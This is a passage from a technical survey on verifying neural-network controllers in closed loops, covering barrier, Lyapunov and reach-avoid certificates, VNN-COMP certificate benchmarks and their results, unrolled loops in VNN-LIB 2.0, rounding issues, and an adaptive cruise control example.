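The query is unsatisfiable for the first plant, but for the second the solver can return $x=0.8$. The query can distinguish the two plants because the network file now includes the plant, which a query about the controller alone could not do. The last assertion is slightly stricter than necessary, since it also rejects a next state with $B$ exactly 0.

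When $B$ is a trained network, it might be negative at states outside the box that the solver searches. The induction uses the step condition at every state with $B(x)\le0$, but the solver checks it only inside the box, so a trajectory could jump from the box to a state where the condition was never checked. This cannot happen with the formula $|x|-1$, which is nonpositive only on $[-1,1]$. For a network, the engineer can add the next state to the outputs and prove that it stays inside the box whenever $B(x)\le0$.

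### Lyapunov functions: getting closer to a target

A barrier certificate keeps the system out of trouble but does not make it settle. A Lyapunov function $V$ does, and it behaves like a store of energy that the loop keeps draining. If the target state is 0, the conditions are

$$V(0)=0,\qquad V(x)>0 \ \text{ and }\ V(F(x))<V(x)\quad\text{for every other } x \text{ in a region around } 0.$$

For $x'=0.5x$, the function $V(x)=|x|$ qualifies, since each step halves it.

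If the set of states with $V(x)\le c$ lies inside the region, it is invariant, because $V$ never rises. If that set is also closed and bounded, $V$ and $F$ are continuous, and 0 is an equilibrium, then every trajectory from the set converges to 0. $V$ cannot level off at a value $a>0$, because the trajectory would then stay among the states with $V$ between $a$ and $c$, where the decrease per step has a positive minimum, and after enough steps $V$ would fall below $a$.

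Strict decrease fails at the target itself, where $V(F(0))$ and $V(0)$ are both zero, so a solver would always report the target as a counterexample. The engineer can leave out a small neighbourhood of the target and check only the ring of states with $c_1\le V(x)\le c_2$. A proof for the ring shows that trajectories starting there reach a value of $V$ below $c_1$, but not that they stay below it. Suppose a loop halves every state with $|x|\ge0.12$ and multiplies every state with $|x|\le0.1$ by 20, with a ReLU network joining the two rules in between. With $V(x)=|x|$, the ring from 0.12 to 1 passes the check, yet a trajectory from 1 goes through 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 and then jumps to 1.25. To exclude this, the engineer also has to prove that no state inside the ring's inner edge jumps past its outer edge.

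### Reaching a goal without a list of time steps

A reach-while-avoid certificate combines the two ideas. It is a function $R$ with a level $b$, a lower bound $m$ and a minimum decrease $\varepsilon>0$. Every initial state has $R(x)\le b$, and every unsafe state has $R(x)>b$. For every state outside the goal with $R(x)\le b$,

$$R(x)\ge m \qquad\text{and}\qquad R(F(x))\le R(x)-\varepsilon.$$

Until a trajectory reaches the goal, $R$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$ per step. If the states at steps 0 to $k$ are all outside the goal, then $m\le R(x(k))\le b-k\varepsilon$, so $k\le(b-m)/\varepsilon$. The trajectory therefore reaches the goal by step $\lfloor(b-m)/\varepsilon\rfloor+1$. It avoids the unsafe set up to and including its arrival, because $R$ is at most $b$ at each of those steps.

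The vehicle from the navigation section moves one unit to the left per step, starts in $[2,3]$, and has to be in $[-0.5,0.5]$ within three steps. The containment check in that section required splitting the initial set. Let $R(x)=x$ for $x\ge-0.5$ and $R(x)=4$ for $x<-0.5$, with $b=3$. The states outside the goal with $R(x)\le3$ are those between 0.5 and 3, so $m=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=1$. This gives $k\le2.5$, so every trajectory arrives by step 3. The certificate proves that the vehicle meets the deadline without splitting the initial set, and it allows different trajectories to arrive at different steps.

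(A ReLU network can't jump the way this $R$ does. If the goal were $[-0.7,0.5]$, a network could climb from −0.5 to above 3 between $x=-0.5$ and $x=-0.7$, and the argument would still work.)

Suppose there is also an obstacle at $x\le-1$. The certificate remains valid, since $R$ is 4 there. But the vehicle that starts at 2 passes through the goal at step 2 and hits the obstacle at step 3. The certificate proves only the weaker reach-avoid formula, $\neg\text{unsafe}\;\mathbf{U}_{[0,d]}\,\text{goal}$, which does not constrain what happens after arrival. To prove safety after arrival as well, one can require that goal states with $R(x)\le b$ also lead to states with $R\le b$. The vehicle does not meet this requirement.

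Such certificates suit spacecraft docking. The ARCH-COMP docking benchmark only limits the spacecraft's speed for 40 seconds and does not require it to reach the docking position. With that position as the goal and excessive speed as the unsafe set, one certificate would cover both arrival and the speed limit.

### How control problems got into VNN-COMP

A control problem has to fit VNN-COMP's file formats, and other benchmarks had already done this by moving part of a property into the network. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes two. In LinearizeNN, the permitted output of an aircraft taxiing controller depends on its input. VNN-LIB could not express that, so the proposers passed the inputs through to the output side and added a linear layer. A power grid benchmark checks physical constraints using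 sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB also cannot express, so its network computes the violations itself. The certificate benchmarks put the plant into the network as well.

LSNC (Lyapunov-stable neural control) entered in 2024. Its plant is a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The ONNX file contains a small ReLU controller, the quadrotor's equations of motion as nonlinear operators, and a quadratic Lyapunov function. In one version the controller reads the state directly, while in the other a second small network estimates the state from measurements. The proposers encoded the objective, Lyapunov stability, partly in the ONNX file and partly in the VNN-LIB file.

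LSNC-ReLU followed in 2025. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it replaces the equations of motion with a shallow ReLU network trained to imitate them, so ReLU is the only nonlinearity in the file. The proposers also trained the controller and the Lyapunov function. The properties concern random rings $c_1<V(x)<c_2$. Because $V$ is not linear in the state, a ring cannot be written as a box of inputs, so the query has to get the value of $V$ from the network.

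The third benchmark, cersyve, comes from researchers at Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon University and covers common control tasks with linear and nonlinear plants. Each ONNX file combines the plant, the control policy, the safety constraint and a trained safety certificate. The VNN-LIB file contains bounds on each state variable and two output inequalities, one for constraint satisfaction, which corresponds to the separation condition, and one for forward invariance, which is the step condition. The description has no start condition, and none is needed because the result is an invariant set that covers every initial set inside it.

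An implication such as the step condition can become a single inequality if the network computes $\min(-B(x),\,B(F(x)))$. This minimum is at least 0 exactly when $B(x)\le0$ and $B(F(x))\ge0$, the two output assertions in the query above.

| | LSNC (2024) | LSNC-ReLU (2025) | cersyve (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant in the file | Quadrotor equations | Learned quadrotor model | Several control tasks |
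| States searched | Random boxes | Random rings | A bounded state space |
| Parameters | 210 and 406 | 275 | 1,000 to 4,000 |
| Network inputs | 8 | 6 | 2 to 6 |
| Instances | 40 | 80 | 12 |
| Best result | 40 proved | 68 proved, 12 violated | 6 proved, 6 violated |

The description of cersyve mentions nine tasks with two models each, which would make 18 instances, but the results cover only 12.

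Certificates are still a small part of the competition. Manino, one of its benchmark chairs, lists them as a separate type of property in slides on the 2025 benchmarks. That type has two benchmarks, while classifier robustness has 13.

### What the solvers managed

α,β-CROWN, a solver from a team led by the University of Illinois, has all the best results in the table and won the competition in both years. The only other tool with a result on LSNC was PyRAT, from the French research agency CEA, which proved 15 of the 40 instances. No other tool has a result on LSNC-ReLU, even though the file contains no operation more complex than a ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team proposed both benchmarks and adjusted the difficulty of LSNC to the time limits, so these results are a weak basis for comparing tools.

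Together, the 40 proofs on LSNC also do not show that the quadrotor is stable. Each instance covers a random box whose width in every input is 0.5 or 0.3 times that of the original region. With eight inputs, a factor of 0.5 leaves 0.4 percent of the volume, so 20 such boxes cover at most 8 percent of the region. With a factor of 0.3, they cover at most about 0.1 percent. (If the version that reads the state directly has only six inputs, its 20 boxes could cover up to 31 percent.) Partial coverage is fine for a solver benchmark, but a stability proof would need boxes that cover the whole region.

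cersyve is a better comparison. Other people proposed it, at least half of the teams voted for it, and six tools have results:

| Tool | Certificates proved | Violations found |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 6 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 6 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 6 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 |
| CORA | 6 | 5, plus one wrong answer |

Finding violations was much easier than proving their absence. SobolBox found all six violations by sampling and local optimisation, without using the network's internals. The tools differed more in how many certificates they could prove. CORA proved as many as the winner but ended this benchmark with −40 points, because a wrong answer loses 150 points and a correct one earns 10.

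These networks are tiny by the competition's standards, yet only one tool solved every cersyve instance. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances, whose networks are at least three times as large. One likely reason, according to cersyve's proposers, is that a certificate has to hold everywhere in the state space, while most benchmarks examine a small neighbourhood of a data point or only part of the space. The α,β-CROWN developers report that a new method for discarding parts of the search cut the problem size and running time for Lyapunov functions by more than half.

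### A failed certificate is not an unsafe system

A violated instance shows that one particular function is not a certificate. The controller may still be safe, as a loop with two state variables demonstrates:

$$x_1'=1.2\,x_2,\qquad x_2'=0.5\,x_1.$$

Both variables start in $[-0.5,0.5]$, and $|x_1|>1$ is unsafe. The function $\max(|x_1|,|x_2|)-1$ meets the start and separation conditions but fails the step condition. At the state $(0,1)$ the function is 0, and the next state is $(1.2,0)$, which is unsafe. But no trajectory from the initial set visits $(0,1)$, because $|x_2|$ never exceeds 0.5.

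Changing the function slightly, to $B(x)=\max(|x_1|,\,1.2|x_2|)-1$, fixes the proof. If $B(x)\le0$, then $|x_1'|=1.2|x_2|\le1$ and $1.2|x_2'|=0.6|x_1|\le0.6$, so $B$ is still at most 0 after the step. $B$ is also at most −0.4 on the initial set and positive on the unsafe set, so the loop is safe.

Every safe discrete-time loop has a barrier certificate. Let $B$ be 0 on all states that trajectories from the initial set visit, and 1 everywhere else. The start condition holds by definition, the separation condition holds because the loop is safe, and the step condition holds because the successor of a visited state is also visited. This function is useless in practice, since computing it would mean solving the original problem, and a small network may not be able to represent it. But because it exists, a failure to certify a safe loop always comes from the choice of function.

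So the six violated cersyve instances are failed certificates, not proof that six controllers are unsafe. The same applies to the 12 violated rings in LSNC-ReLU, because a Lyapunov function that fails in one ring may still work on a smaller set, and another function may work on the whole region.

When verification fails, an engineer can simulate the loop from the counterexample state to see whether anything bad follows, and then check whether the system can reach that state. The counterexample can also help to train a better certificate. The full cersyve toolkit includes training guided by verification, and the benchmark supplies a pre-trained and a fine-tuned certificate for each task. The six proofs and six violations are consistent with fine-tuning having repaired every certificate, but Kaulen and colleagues do not break the results down by model.

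### What a reader of the query can no longer see

As with Hashemi and colleagues' compiled formulas, a reader can't recover the requirement from the query. The VNN-LIB text for $B(x)=|x|-1$ is the same for both plants and would be the same for any unsafe set, whether the property is about a speed limit or a collision.

This matters because a mistake in the network file is hard to notice. The printed update for VerticalCAS had the wrong sign for time, which someone reading the equation could notice. In an ONNX file, the same error would be one number among hundreds, and the solver would correctly prove a property of the wrong plant.

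Testing the file catches many such errors. If the network also returns the next state, an engineer can run it on a few thousand states and compare the results with a trusted simulator. The engineer can also check that $B$ is positive on some known unsafe states. These tests do not prove that the file is right, but they would immediately reveal a reversed sign.

The other remedy is documentation. For its 2026 competition, VNN-COMP invited papers of four to six pages on individual benchmarks (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*). The suggested contents include the formal properties, assumptions and limitations. However, the papers are optional, and no tool can check that the prose matches the files.

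### The plant inside the file

As with Hashemi and colleagues' learned plants, the proof holds only for the plant model in the file. This matters more for LSNC-ReLU than for LSNC, because LSNC-ReLU uses a learned model that approximates the quadrotor's equations, while LSNC uses the equations themselves.

Certificates cope with model error better than a compiled trajectory does. Suppose the solver proves a stronger step condition, that $B(x)\le0$ implies $B(F(x))\le-\delta$. Suppose also that the true next state is never further than $e$ from the predicted one, and that $B$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then $B$ at the true next state is at most $-\delta+Le$, which is still at most 0 if

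$$e\le\delta/L.$$

The true state is therefore still in the invariant set, and the same argument applies at the next step, so errors do not accumulate. For $x'=0.5x$ and $B(x)=|x|-1$, $\delta=0.5$ and $L=1$, so the model may be wrong by up to 0.5 at every step, for any number of steps. In a compiled trajectory, by contrast, the permitted error per step shrinks as the horizon grows.

The margin exists only if the loop pulls states inwards. The loop $x'=-x$ also keeps $|x|\le1$ forever, but a state at the edge moves to the opposite edge, so $\delta$ is 0 and any model error could break the proof. The bound $e$ must hold at every state in the invariant set, much as it must hold at every state for the compiled networks.

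A margin also deals with rounding. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another because the hardware rounded differently, so they scored the competition both strictly and with a tolerance of one millionth. The cersyve results were the same under both.

A disturbance with known bounds can be added to the query as an extra input. For the loop $x'=0.5x+w$ with $|w|\le0.4$, X_1 would stand for $w$, and the query would remain unsatisfiable because $B$ is at most −0.1 after every step. The solver considers every permitted $w$ together with every state, and the induction applies the result at each step, so the proof covers disturbances that vary over time, which JuliaReach's proof for the unicycle did not.

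The step in the file is usually discrete, so the induction covers only the sampling instants. As with the sampled STL formula, the unsafe set then needs a margin for the plant's motion between samples. If the file uses an Euler step, the bound $e$ must also include the Euler error.

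## VNN-LIB 2.0: a bounded run written as repeated copies of the network

In the certificate benchmarks, the network file includes the plant because a VNN-LIB 1.0 query can constrain only one network. Version 2.0 allows several networks in one query and equations between them. The plant can therefore be written in the query itself, where a reader can check it, and each step of the run gets its own copy of the controller. But the query covers only the steps written out in it.

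### What the new version adds

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version on 14 December 2025. A query now states its version number, declares its networks and then lists its assertions. Five changes matter for control loops:

- **Several networks.** Each declaration names a network and its inputs and outputs. The user tells the solver separately which ONNX file belongs to which name.
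- **Copies.** The keyword `equal-to` says that two declarations refer to the same model file.
- **Types.** Every input and output has a numeric type, such as `float32` or `real`.
- **Arithmetic between variables.** An assertion can add, subtract and multiply variables, including variables of different networks.
- **A formal semantics.** A query is satisfiable if some choice of values for all the declared inputs makes every assertion true, where the networks determine the outputs.

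The sources disagree on whether the arithmetic is new. Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list linear arithmetic constraints among the things version 1.0 could not express. LinearizeNN supports the second view, since its proposers had to add a layer to their network to compare an output with a linear function of the inputs.

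ONNX has no formal semantics, so Roy and colleagues define the meaning of a VNN-LIB query relative to whatever function the model format assigns to each file. Two solvers that interpret an ONNX operator differently can still give different answers to the same query.

### Two steps of a loop

The earlier plant $x(k+1)=2.5\,x(k)+N(x(k))$ with $N(x)=-x$ makes a small example. Let $x_0$ start in $[-0.5,0.5]$, and require $|x|\le1$ after the first and second steps. The complete query is

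```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network first
  (declare-input  x0 real [1])
  (declare-output u0 real [1]))

(declare-network second
  (equal-to first)
  (declare-input  x1 real [1])
  (declare-output u1 real [1]))

; the initial set
(assert (>= x0[0] -0.5))
(assert (<= x0[0] 0.5))

; the plant moves from x0 to x1
(assert (== x1[0] (+ (* 2.5 x0[0]) u0[0])))

; |x| is above 1 after the first or second step
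(assert (or
  (> x1[0] 1.0)
  (< x1[0] -1.0)
  (> (+ (* 2.5 x1[0]) u1[0]) 1.0)
  (< (+ (* 2.5 x1[0]) u1[0]) -1.0)))
```

The `[1]` after each type means that the variable has one element, so `x0[0]` is the only element of `x0`. The state after the second step has no variable because no network takes it as input, so the last two lines compute it.

The start $x_0=0.5$ satisfies the query. The first copy of the network returns $-0.5$, and the plant moves to $1.25-0.5=0.75$. The second copy returns $-0.75$, and the plant moves to $1.875-0.75=1.125$, which is above 1, so the requirement is false.

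The query for the plant with the factor 1.5 would replace 2.5 with 1.5 in three places and keep the same ONNX file. The state would then be at most 0.25 after one step and 0.125 after two, so the query would be unsatisfiable.

This use of the format is derived from the published grammar. Roy and colleagues give monotonicity and global robustness as uses of `equal-to`. Both properties compare a network's outputs on two separate inputs, without feeding the output of one copy into the next.

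A user of version 1.0 could get the same answer by merging the controller copies and the plant into one ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that the deployed system does not run the merged file, and that a solver cannot tell which parts of it are copies. With `equal-to`, the solver can reuse results from one copy for another, which they expect to improve efficiency drastically, though they report no measurements. A loop limits this reuse because its copies can receive different ranges of inputs. Bounds on $N$ for inputs in $[-0.5,0.5]$ do not apply to the second copy, whose input can be as large as 0.75. The solver would have to compute bounds for a range that covers the inputs to both copies.

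The specification can also include conversions that are missing from the ARCH-COMP files and described only in prose. For the TORA controller whose torque is the network's output minus 10, the plant's equation would include the subtraction.

### From a formula to "and" and "or"

The last assertion above is the negation of "always $|x|\le1$" over steps 1 and 2. Any STL formula with bounded intervals translates in a similar way in discrete time. Let $T(\varphi,k)$ be the assertion that $\varphi$ is true at step $k$. A comparison becomes the same comparison on the variables of step $k$, and "and" and "or" stay as they are. The temporal operators become

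$$T(\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\varphi,\,k)=\bigwedge_{i=a}^{b}T(\varphi,\,k+i),\qquad T(\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\varphi,\,k)=\bigvee_{i=a}^{b}T(\varphi,\,k+i),$$

$$T(\varphi_1\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2,\,k)=\bigvee_{i=a}^{b}\Bigl(T(\varphi_2,\,k+i)\wedge\bigwedge_{j=1}^{i-1}T(\varphi_1,\,k+j)\Bigr).$$

The inner "and" follows Maler and Nickovic's definition of "until". For the definition of Serizawa and colleagues, $j$ would run from 0 to $i$.

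VNN-LIB 2.0 has no "not", so the writer has to push every negation down to the comparisons. Doing so swaps "and" with "or" and "always" with "eventually", and turns $\le$ into $>$. The query then asserts $T(\neg\varphi,0)$, because the solver searches for a violation.

For the pendulum's $\mathbf{G}_{[0.5,1]}(0\le\theta\le1)$, the violation is an "or" of 22 comparisons, two for each step from 10 to 20. The violation of a reach requirement is an "and" instead, because the trajectory has to miss the goal at every step up to the deadline.

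The earlier vehicle moves one unit to the left per step, from a start in $[2,3]$, and has to be in $[-0.5,0.5]$ within three steps. Its controller can be a network that always returns −1. The vehicle misses the goal at step 2 only if it starts above 2.5, and at step 3 only if it starts below 2.5. No start meets both conditions, so the query is unsatisfiable and the requirement holds. Unlike the containment check on reachable sets, the query does not require splitting the initial set.

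Nested operators make the text long. Suppose someone samples the magnetic levitation signals every 0.1 seconds. The outer "always" covers 361 samples. For each of them the formula has one premise and 21 possible starts of a settled second, which contains 11 samples. That makes

$$361\times(1+21\times11)=83{,}752$$

tolerance conditions, although the run has only 401 samples. Most of the conditions are repetitions, but the grammar has no way to name a condition once and refer to it later. The ReLU encoding of STL avoids the repetition, at the cost of hiding the formula in a network file.

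### Plants that the arithmetic cannot describe

VNN-LIB 2.0 has no differential equations, so a query can only contain a rule for getting from one sample to the next. Cordeiro and colleagues note that verifying control systems requires specifications with continuous variables and differential equations, which the usual tools for neural networks do not support.

For a linear plant with sample-and-hold, such a rule can be exact. The earlier cart with position $x$, velocity $v$ and acceleration $u$ has a control period of one second, so

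$$x_1=x_0+v_0+\tfrac12u_0,\qquad v_1=v_0+u_0.$$

The query can also check the cart's position between samples without another copy of the network, because the command doesn't change until the next sample. Half a second into the first period, the position is $x_0+0.5\,v_0+0.125\,u_0$. One comparison on this expression detects the overshoot that the sampled formula missed.

For nonlinear plants, the grammar offers only polynomials. It has no division, square root or sine. Some conditions need rewriting to fit. The docking benchmark limits the spacecraft's speed to $0.2+2n\sqrt{s_x^2+s_y^2}$, which contains a square root. With

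$$A=\dot s_x^2+\dot s_y^2-0.04-4n^2(s_x^2+s_y^2),$$

squaring twice shows that the spacecraft is too fast exactly when $A>0$ and $A^2>0.64\,n^2(s_x^2+s_y^2)$. Both conditions use only multiplication, addition and subtraction, although a solver may find a fourth-degree polynomial hard.

The pendulum's equation contains $\sin\theta$, which cannot be written exactly as a polynomial. A query can instead declare the plant step as a second ONNX model, since ONNX has a sine operator. The model takes the angle, velocity and torque, and returns the next angle and velocity. For the benchmark's one-second run, the query would declare 20 copies of the controller and 20 copies of the plant. It would need three equations per step to feed the plant and two per step to feed the next controller copy, 98 in all. Both files must use the same version of ONNX's operator set, because solvers should otherwise report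 an error. The query text then shows how the controller and plant connect, but the plant's equation is again in a separate file, where a wrong sign is hard to see.

The other way is to replace the sine by bounds. For angles between 1 and 1.175, the range in which the pendulum starts,

$$0.84+0.46(\theta-1)\;\le\;\sin\theta\;\le\;0.846+0.46(\theta-1).$$

The next velocity is an input of the second controller copy, so the query can constrain it with two inequalities instead of one equation. The torque and the angle then confine it to an interval of width 0.0006. This is an over-approximation, so only "unsatisfiable" carries over to the exact query. Later steps need bounds over a wider range of angles, where a single pair of lines becomes too loose, so those bounds must consist of several line segments.

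*OVERT* (2021) automates this kind of approximation outside VNN-LIB. It replaces the nonlinear functions in a discrete-time plant with piecewise-linear bounds, so that the whole loop, like a ReLU network, consists of piecewise-linear relations. It then writes out the loop step by step and, in its experiments, passes the result to a mixed-integer solver, which optimises over both continuous variables and yes-or-no choices. Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER with tools including OVERTVerify, the verification package from *OVERT*.

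### One step more each time

The run can be checked in stages, as in bounded model checking, a standard method for hardware and software. The first query checks for a violation after one step, the second for one after two steps, and so on. Each query can assume that the earlier states were safe, since earlier queries have already ruled out violations there. In the two-step example, the first query would need one copy of $N$ and be unsatisfiable. The second could then add $|x_1|\le1$, which gives the solver a finite range for the second copy's input. The query above doesn't state this range, so the solver has to derive one from the plant's equation.

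In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) applied bounded model checking to controllers trained with reinforcement learning. *NN4SysBench*, a benchmark suite for networks in computer systems, contains a loop of this kind, in which a network reads the condition of an internet connection and changes the sending rate, the connection reacts, and the network runs again. The suite lists a property over multiple steps of this loop as a "temporal specification" and reports running times for two solvers, α,β-CROWN and Marabou.

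A series of such queries proves nothing about the steps beyond the last one. Suppose the loop $x'=1.5x$ starts with $|x_0|\le0.01$. After eleven steps $|x|$ is at most 0.865, so the first eleven queries return no violation. The twelfth returns one, because the state can then reach 1.297. A certificate can prove the property for unbounded time.

The computation needed also grows with the number of steps. The file grows only in proportion to it, at least for an unnested formula. But the pendulum's controller has 50 ReLU units, so 20 copies have 1,000, and in the worst case a solver has to consider every combination of units being on or off. CartPole would need 500 copies of its controller.

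Bounds on the variables also loosen, as they do in reachability analysis. If a solver bounds $x$ and $N(x)$ separately in the safe loop $x'=1.5x+N(x)$, the range grows by a factor of 2.5 at every step. If $|x|\le1$ at the start, the bound on $|x|$ after ten steps is about 9,537, while its true value is at most 0.001.

One can also split a long run across several queries. If a query shows that every trajectory is in a certain box after ten steps, the next query can start from that box with fresh copies of the network. This keeps the queries small but discards information about which states in the box a trajectory can reach. *OVERT* proposes a compromise, which it calls a hybrid-symbolic method, that is meant to keep the reachable sets tight and the computation manageable.

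For a long run, the writer also has to point every copy at the first declaration, because Roy and colleagues do not allow `equal-to` to refer to a network that itself has an `equal-to`. This rule prevents circular references, and it doesn't limit what a query can express, since all the copies are equal.

### A single "exists"

The formal semantics puts one "there exists" in front of all the declared inputs. This suits the usual closed-loop requirement that every trajectory satisfies a formula, because a violation is a single trajectory, and the solver can choose both its initial state and its sequence of disturbances.

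A disturbance that is added to the state does not need its own variable. For $x_1=2.5x_0+u_0+w$ with $|w|\le0.1$, the query can require $x_1$ to lie within 0.1 of $2.5x_0+u_0$. The solver may use a different $w$ at every step, so a proof covers disturbances that vary over time. A disturbance that affects two state variables at once is harder to write, because the grammar requires every variable to belong to a network. The disturbance $w$ would have to be an input of the plant model, or of a dummy network that exists only to supply it.

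VerticalCAS would suit this format better than most benchmarks because its plant is linear and already runs in discrete time. An "or" over the permitted accelerations would cover every choice the pilot can make, including choices that change the later advisories. One query could therefore settle the open case, in which the ownship starts with a climb rate of −19.5 feet per second. The query would declare up to 90 networks, nine for each of ten steps, and a dummy input per step to record the previous advisory. It is unclear whether any solver could answer it in reasonable time.

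VNN-LIB 2.0 cannot express whether a good command is available, because its queries have "exists" but not "every". Take $x'=x+u+w$ with $|x|\le1$, $|u|\le1$ and $|w|\le0.5$, and suppose the property to check is that from every such $x$, some command $u$ keeps $|x'|\le1$ for every $w$. This holds because $u=-x$ leaves only the disturbance. The correct negation is that there is a state from which every command fails for some $w$. A query with $x$, $u$ and $w$ as inputs and $|x'|>1$ as the condition is satisfiable even though the property holds, for instance with $x=1$ and $u=1$, because the solver can choose a bad command as well as a bad disturbance.

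This limit affects the design of controllers more than their verification, because once a network determines $u$, there is no command left to choose. The limit does rule out problems like the one DeepSTLReach addresses, which is finding the states from which some control signal can satisfy a formula.

### Equations and rounding

The two-step query uses the type `real`, which lets the solver treat the network as a function on real numbers. Roy and colleagues warn that the result may be unsound, because the deployed network rounds its calculations. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a method that searches for floating-point counterexamples to properties a solver has proved for real numbers.

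With `float32`, the usual 32-bit type, the query includes rounding in both the network and the plant. The type system does not convert between types, and a query that uses `real` must use it everywhere. A query therefore cannot combine a controller that rounds with a physical plant that doesn't, although the actual system has both.

A tiny rounding error makes an equation false. In exact arithmetic, the start $x_0=0.46$ leads to $x_1=0.69$ and then to 1.035, which is a violation. But the 32-bit numbers closest to 0.46 and 0.69 do not satisfy the query's equation. Computing $2.5\,x_0+u_0$ with rounding after each operation gives about 0.68999994, one representable number below the one closest to 0.69. A solver that works with real numbers and rounds its answer at the end would report a pair of inputs that fails the check.

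Writing the equation with $x_1$ alone on one side ensures that it has a solution, apart from overflow, because the other side evaluates to a 32-bit number and $x_1$ can take exactly that value. Moving $2.5\,x_0$ to the left may leave no value of $x_1$ that makes both sides equal.

VNN-COMP changed its own rules on rounding in 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, the inputs of a counterexample must now satisfy the specification exactly, while the outputs may miss it by up to $10^{-4}$. A counterexample that needs this tolerance earns full points but does not count as evidence against a tool that claims a proof. The rule does not fit unrolled loops well, because the linking equation contains both an input and an output. Applying the tolerance to every link would be risky. With errors of $10^{-4}$ per step, a loop that multiplies errors by 1.5 can be off by

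$$10^{-4}\,(1+1.5+\dots+1.5^{19})\approx0.66$$

after 20 steps. It would be safer to take only the initial state from the solver's answer and run the loop forwards from there.

### Which solvers accept such queries

All 24 benchmarks in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 came in both versions of VNN-LIB, so a solver could still use version 1.0. Four of the six benchmarks in the extended track came only in version 2.0. Two of these four concern ACAS Xu, and their names, "monotonic" and "isomorphic", suggest queries that compare two networks or two copies of one. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of any of the four.

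The total scores still give some indication of which tools could read the benchmarks. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, so the maximum for the extended track is 600.

| Tool | Extended-track score | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 600 | Best score on all six benchmarks |
| Vibecheck | 574 | Scored on all six |
| PyRAT | 478 | Scored on at least five; its developers state that it supports multiple networks |
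| NNV | 271.3 | Scored on at least one of the four that need version 2.0 |
| n2v | 178 | Could come entirely from version 1.0 benchmarks |
| CORA | 158 | Scored on both ACAS Xu benchmarks, the only extended ones on its list |

Vibecheck is a new solver that its developers wrote with an AI coding assistant, and n2v is a Python successor to NNV. Another entrant, SobolBox, accepts only VNN-LIB 1.0. The standard allows for such differences by letting a solver report, through a common command-line interface, that it handles only single-network queries.

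However, comparing two copies is easier than running a loop. The assertions in a monotonicity query relate the two copies' inputs and compare their outputs, whereas an unrolled loop needs equations that make each copy's input depend on the previous copy's output. The scores do not show whether any of these tools accepts one such equation, let alone 20 in a row.

The competition did include control loops in the older form, with the plant inside the network file. On cersyve, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each solved all 12 instances. On LSNC-ReLU, which only α,β-CROWN had managed in 2025, Vibecheck also solved all 80 instances. NNV found nine of that benchmark's 12 violated rings and PyRAT found eight, but neither proved any of the other rings. Both benchmarks check a single step of the loop.

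Only the benchmark "adaptive_cruise_control_non_linear_2026", one of the four that need version 2.0, might encode a loop over several steps. It has one network file and 50 specifications. The single file is consistent with an unrolled loop, because all copies of the controller would share it, but it is equally consistent with a nonlinear condition on one evaluation of the network.

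## Adaptive cruise control: from a five-second requirement to one without a time limit

A query that encodes a fixed number of steps suits a task with a natural end, such as docking. But a car using cruise control may follow another car for hours, and nobody knows in advance for how long.

### The benchmark and the sixth second

In the ARCH-COMP cruise control benchmark, the car with the controller, called the ego car, follows a lead car. Every 0.1 seconds the network reads the set speed (30), the desired time gap (1.4 seconds), the ego speed, the distance and the relative speed, and returns an acceleration command $a_c$. The car follows the command with a lag:

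$$\dot a=-2a+2a_c-0.0001\,v^2.$$

At the start the lead car is 79 to 100 metres ahead and drives at about 32 metres per second, while the ego car drives at about 30. The lead car then brakes with a command of −2. The requirement is

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,5]}\,(D\ge 10+1.4\,v_{ego}),$$

where $D$ is the distance. Sasaki and colleagues introduce this as a check for collisions, but the formula is stricter, since at a speed of 30 it demands a distance of 52 metres. All four tools proved it in 2026. immrax took 0.12 seconds (with continuous feedback), JuliaReach 0.49, CROWN-Reach 2.9 and CORA 3.2.

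None of these proofs covers anything after five seconds. The requirement is also so short that a controller could satisfy it by holding the ego car's speed, without reacting to the lead car at all. In the worst case, the distance between the cars after $t$ seconds would be about $78.5+2.8t-1.03t^2$ metres. After 5 seconds, 67 metres would remain, which is more than the required 52.3. The controller would break the distance rule after about 6.6 seconds and hit the lead car after about 10. The benchmark's network may do much better, but meeting the five-second requirement doesn't show that it does.

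Extending the horizon helps only until the lead car stops, after about 16 seconds. From then on, the car drives backwards in the model, because nothing in the equations holds its speed at zero.

The distance rule also cannot serve as an invariant set. An ego car travelling at 30 metres per second satisfies the rule when the lead car is standing still 52 metres ahead, but at its maximum deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the ego car needs 90 metres to stop. A proof without a time limit requires an invariant set that depends on both cars' speeds.

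### After any number of repetitions

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a logic for statements about programs that mix computation with differential equations. Its typical safety statement has the form

$$\text{init}\;\rightarrow\;[(\text{ctrl};\,\text{plant})^*]\;\text{safe}.$$

The semicolon means "and then", the star means "repeated any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". So the statement means that, from every initial state, the system is safe after any number of rounds in which the controller acts and then the plant evolves. Unlike an STL formula, it includes the initial set, the controller and the plant.

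Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the method with a deliberately unrealistic car. It has a position $p$, its controller sets the velocity $v$ directly, and $p$ must stay positive. The controller runs at least every $T$ seconds. The two parts of the program are:

- ctrl: choose any $v$ with $p+Tv>0$.
- plant: follow $\dot p=v$ for at most $T$ seconds.

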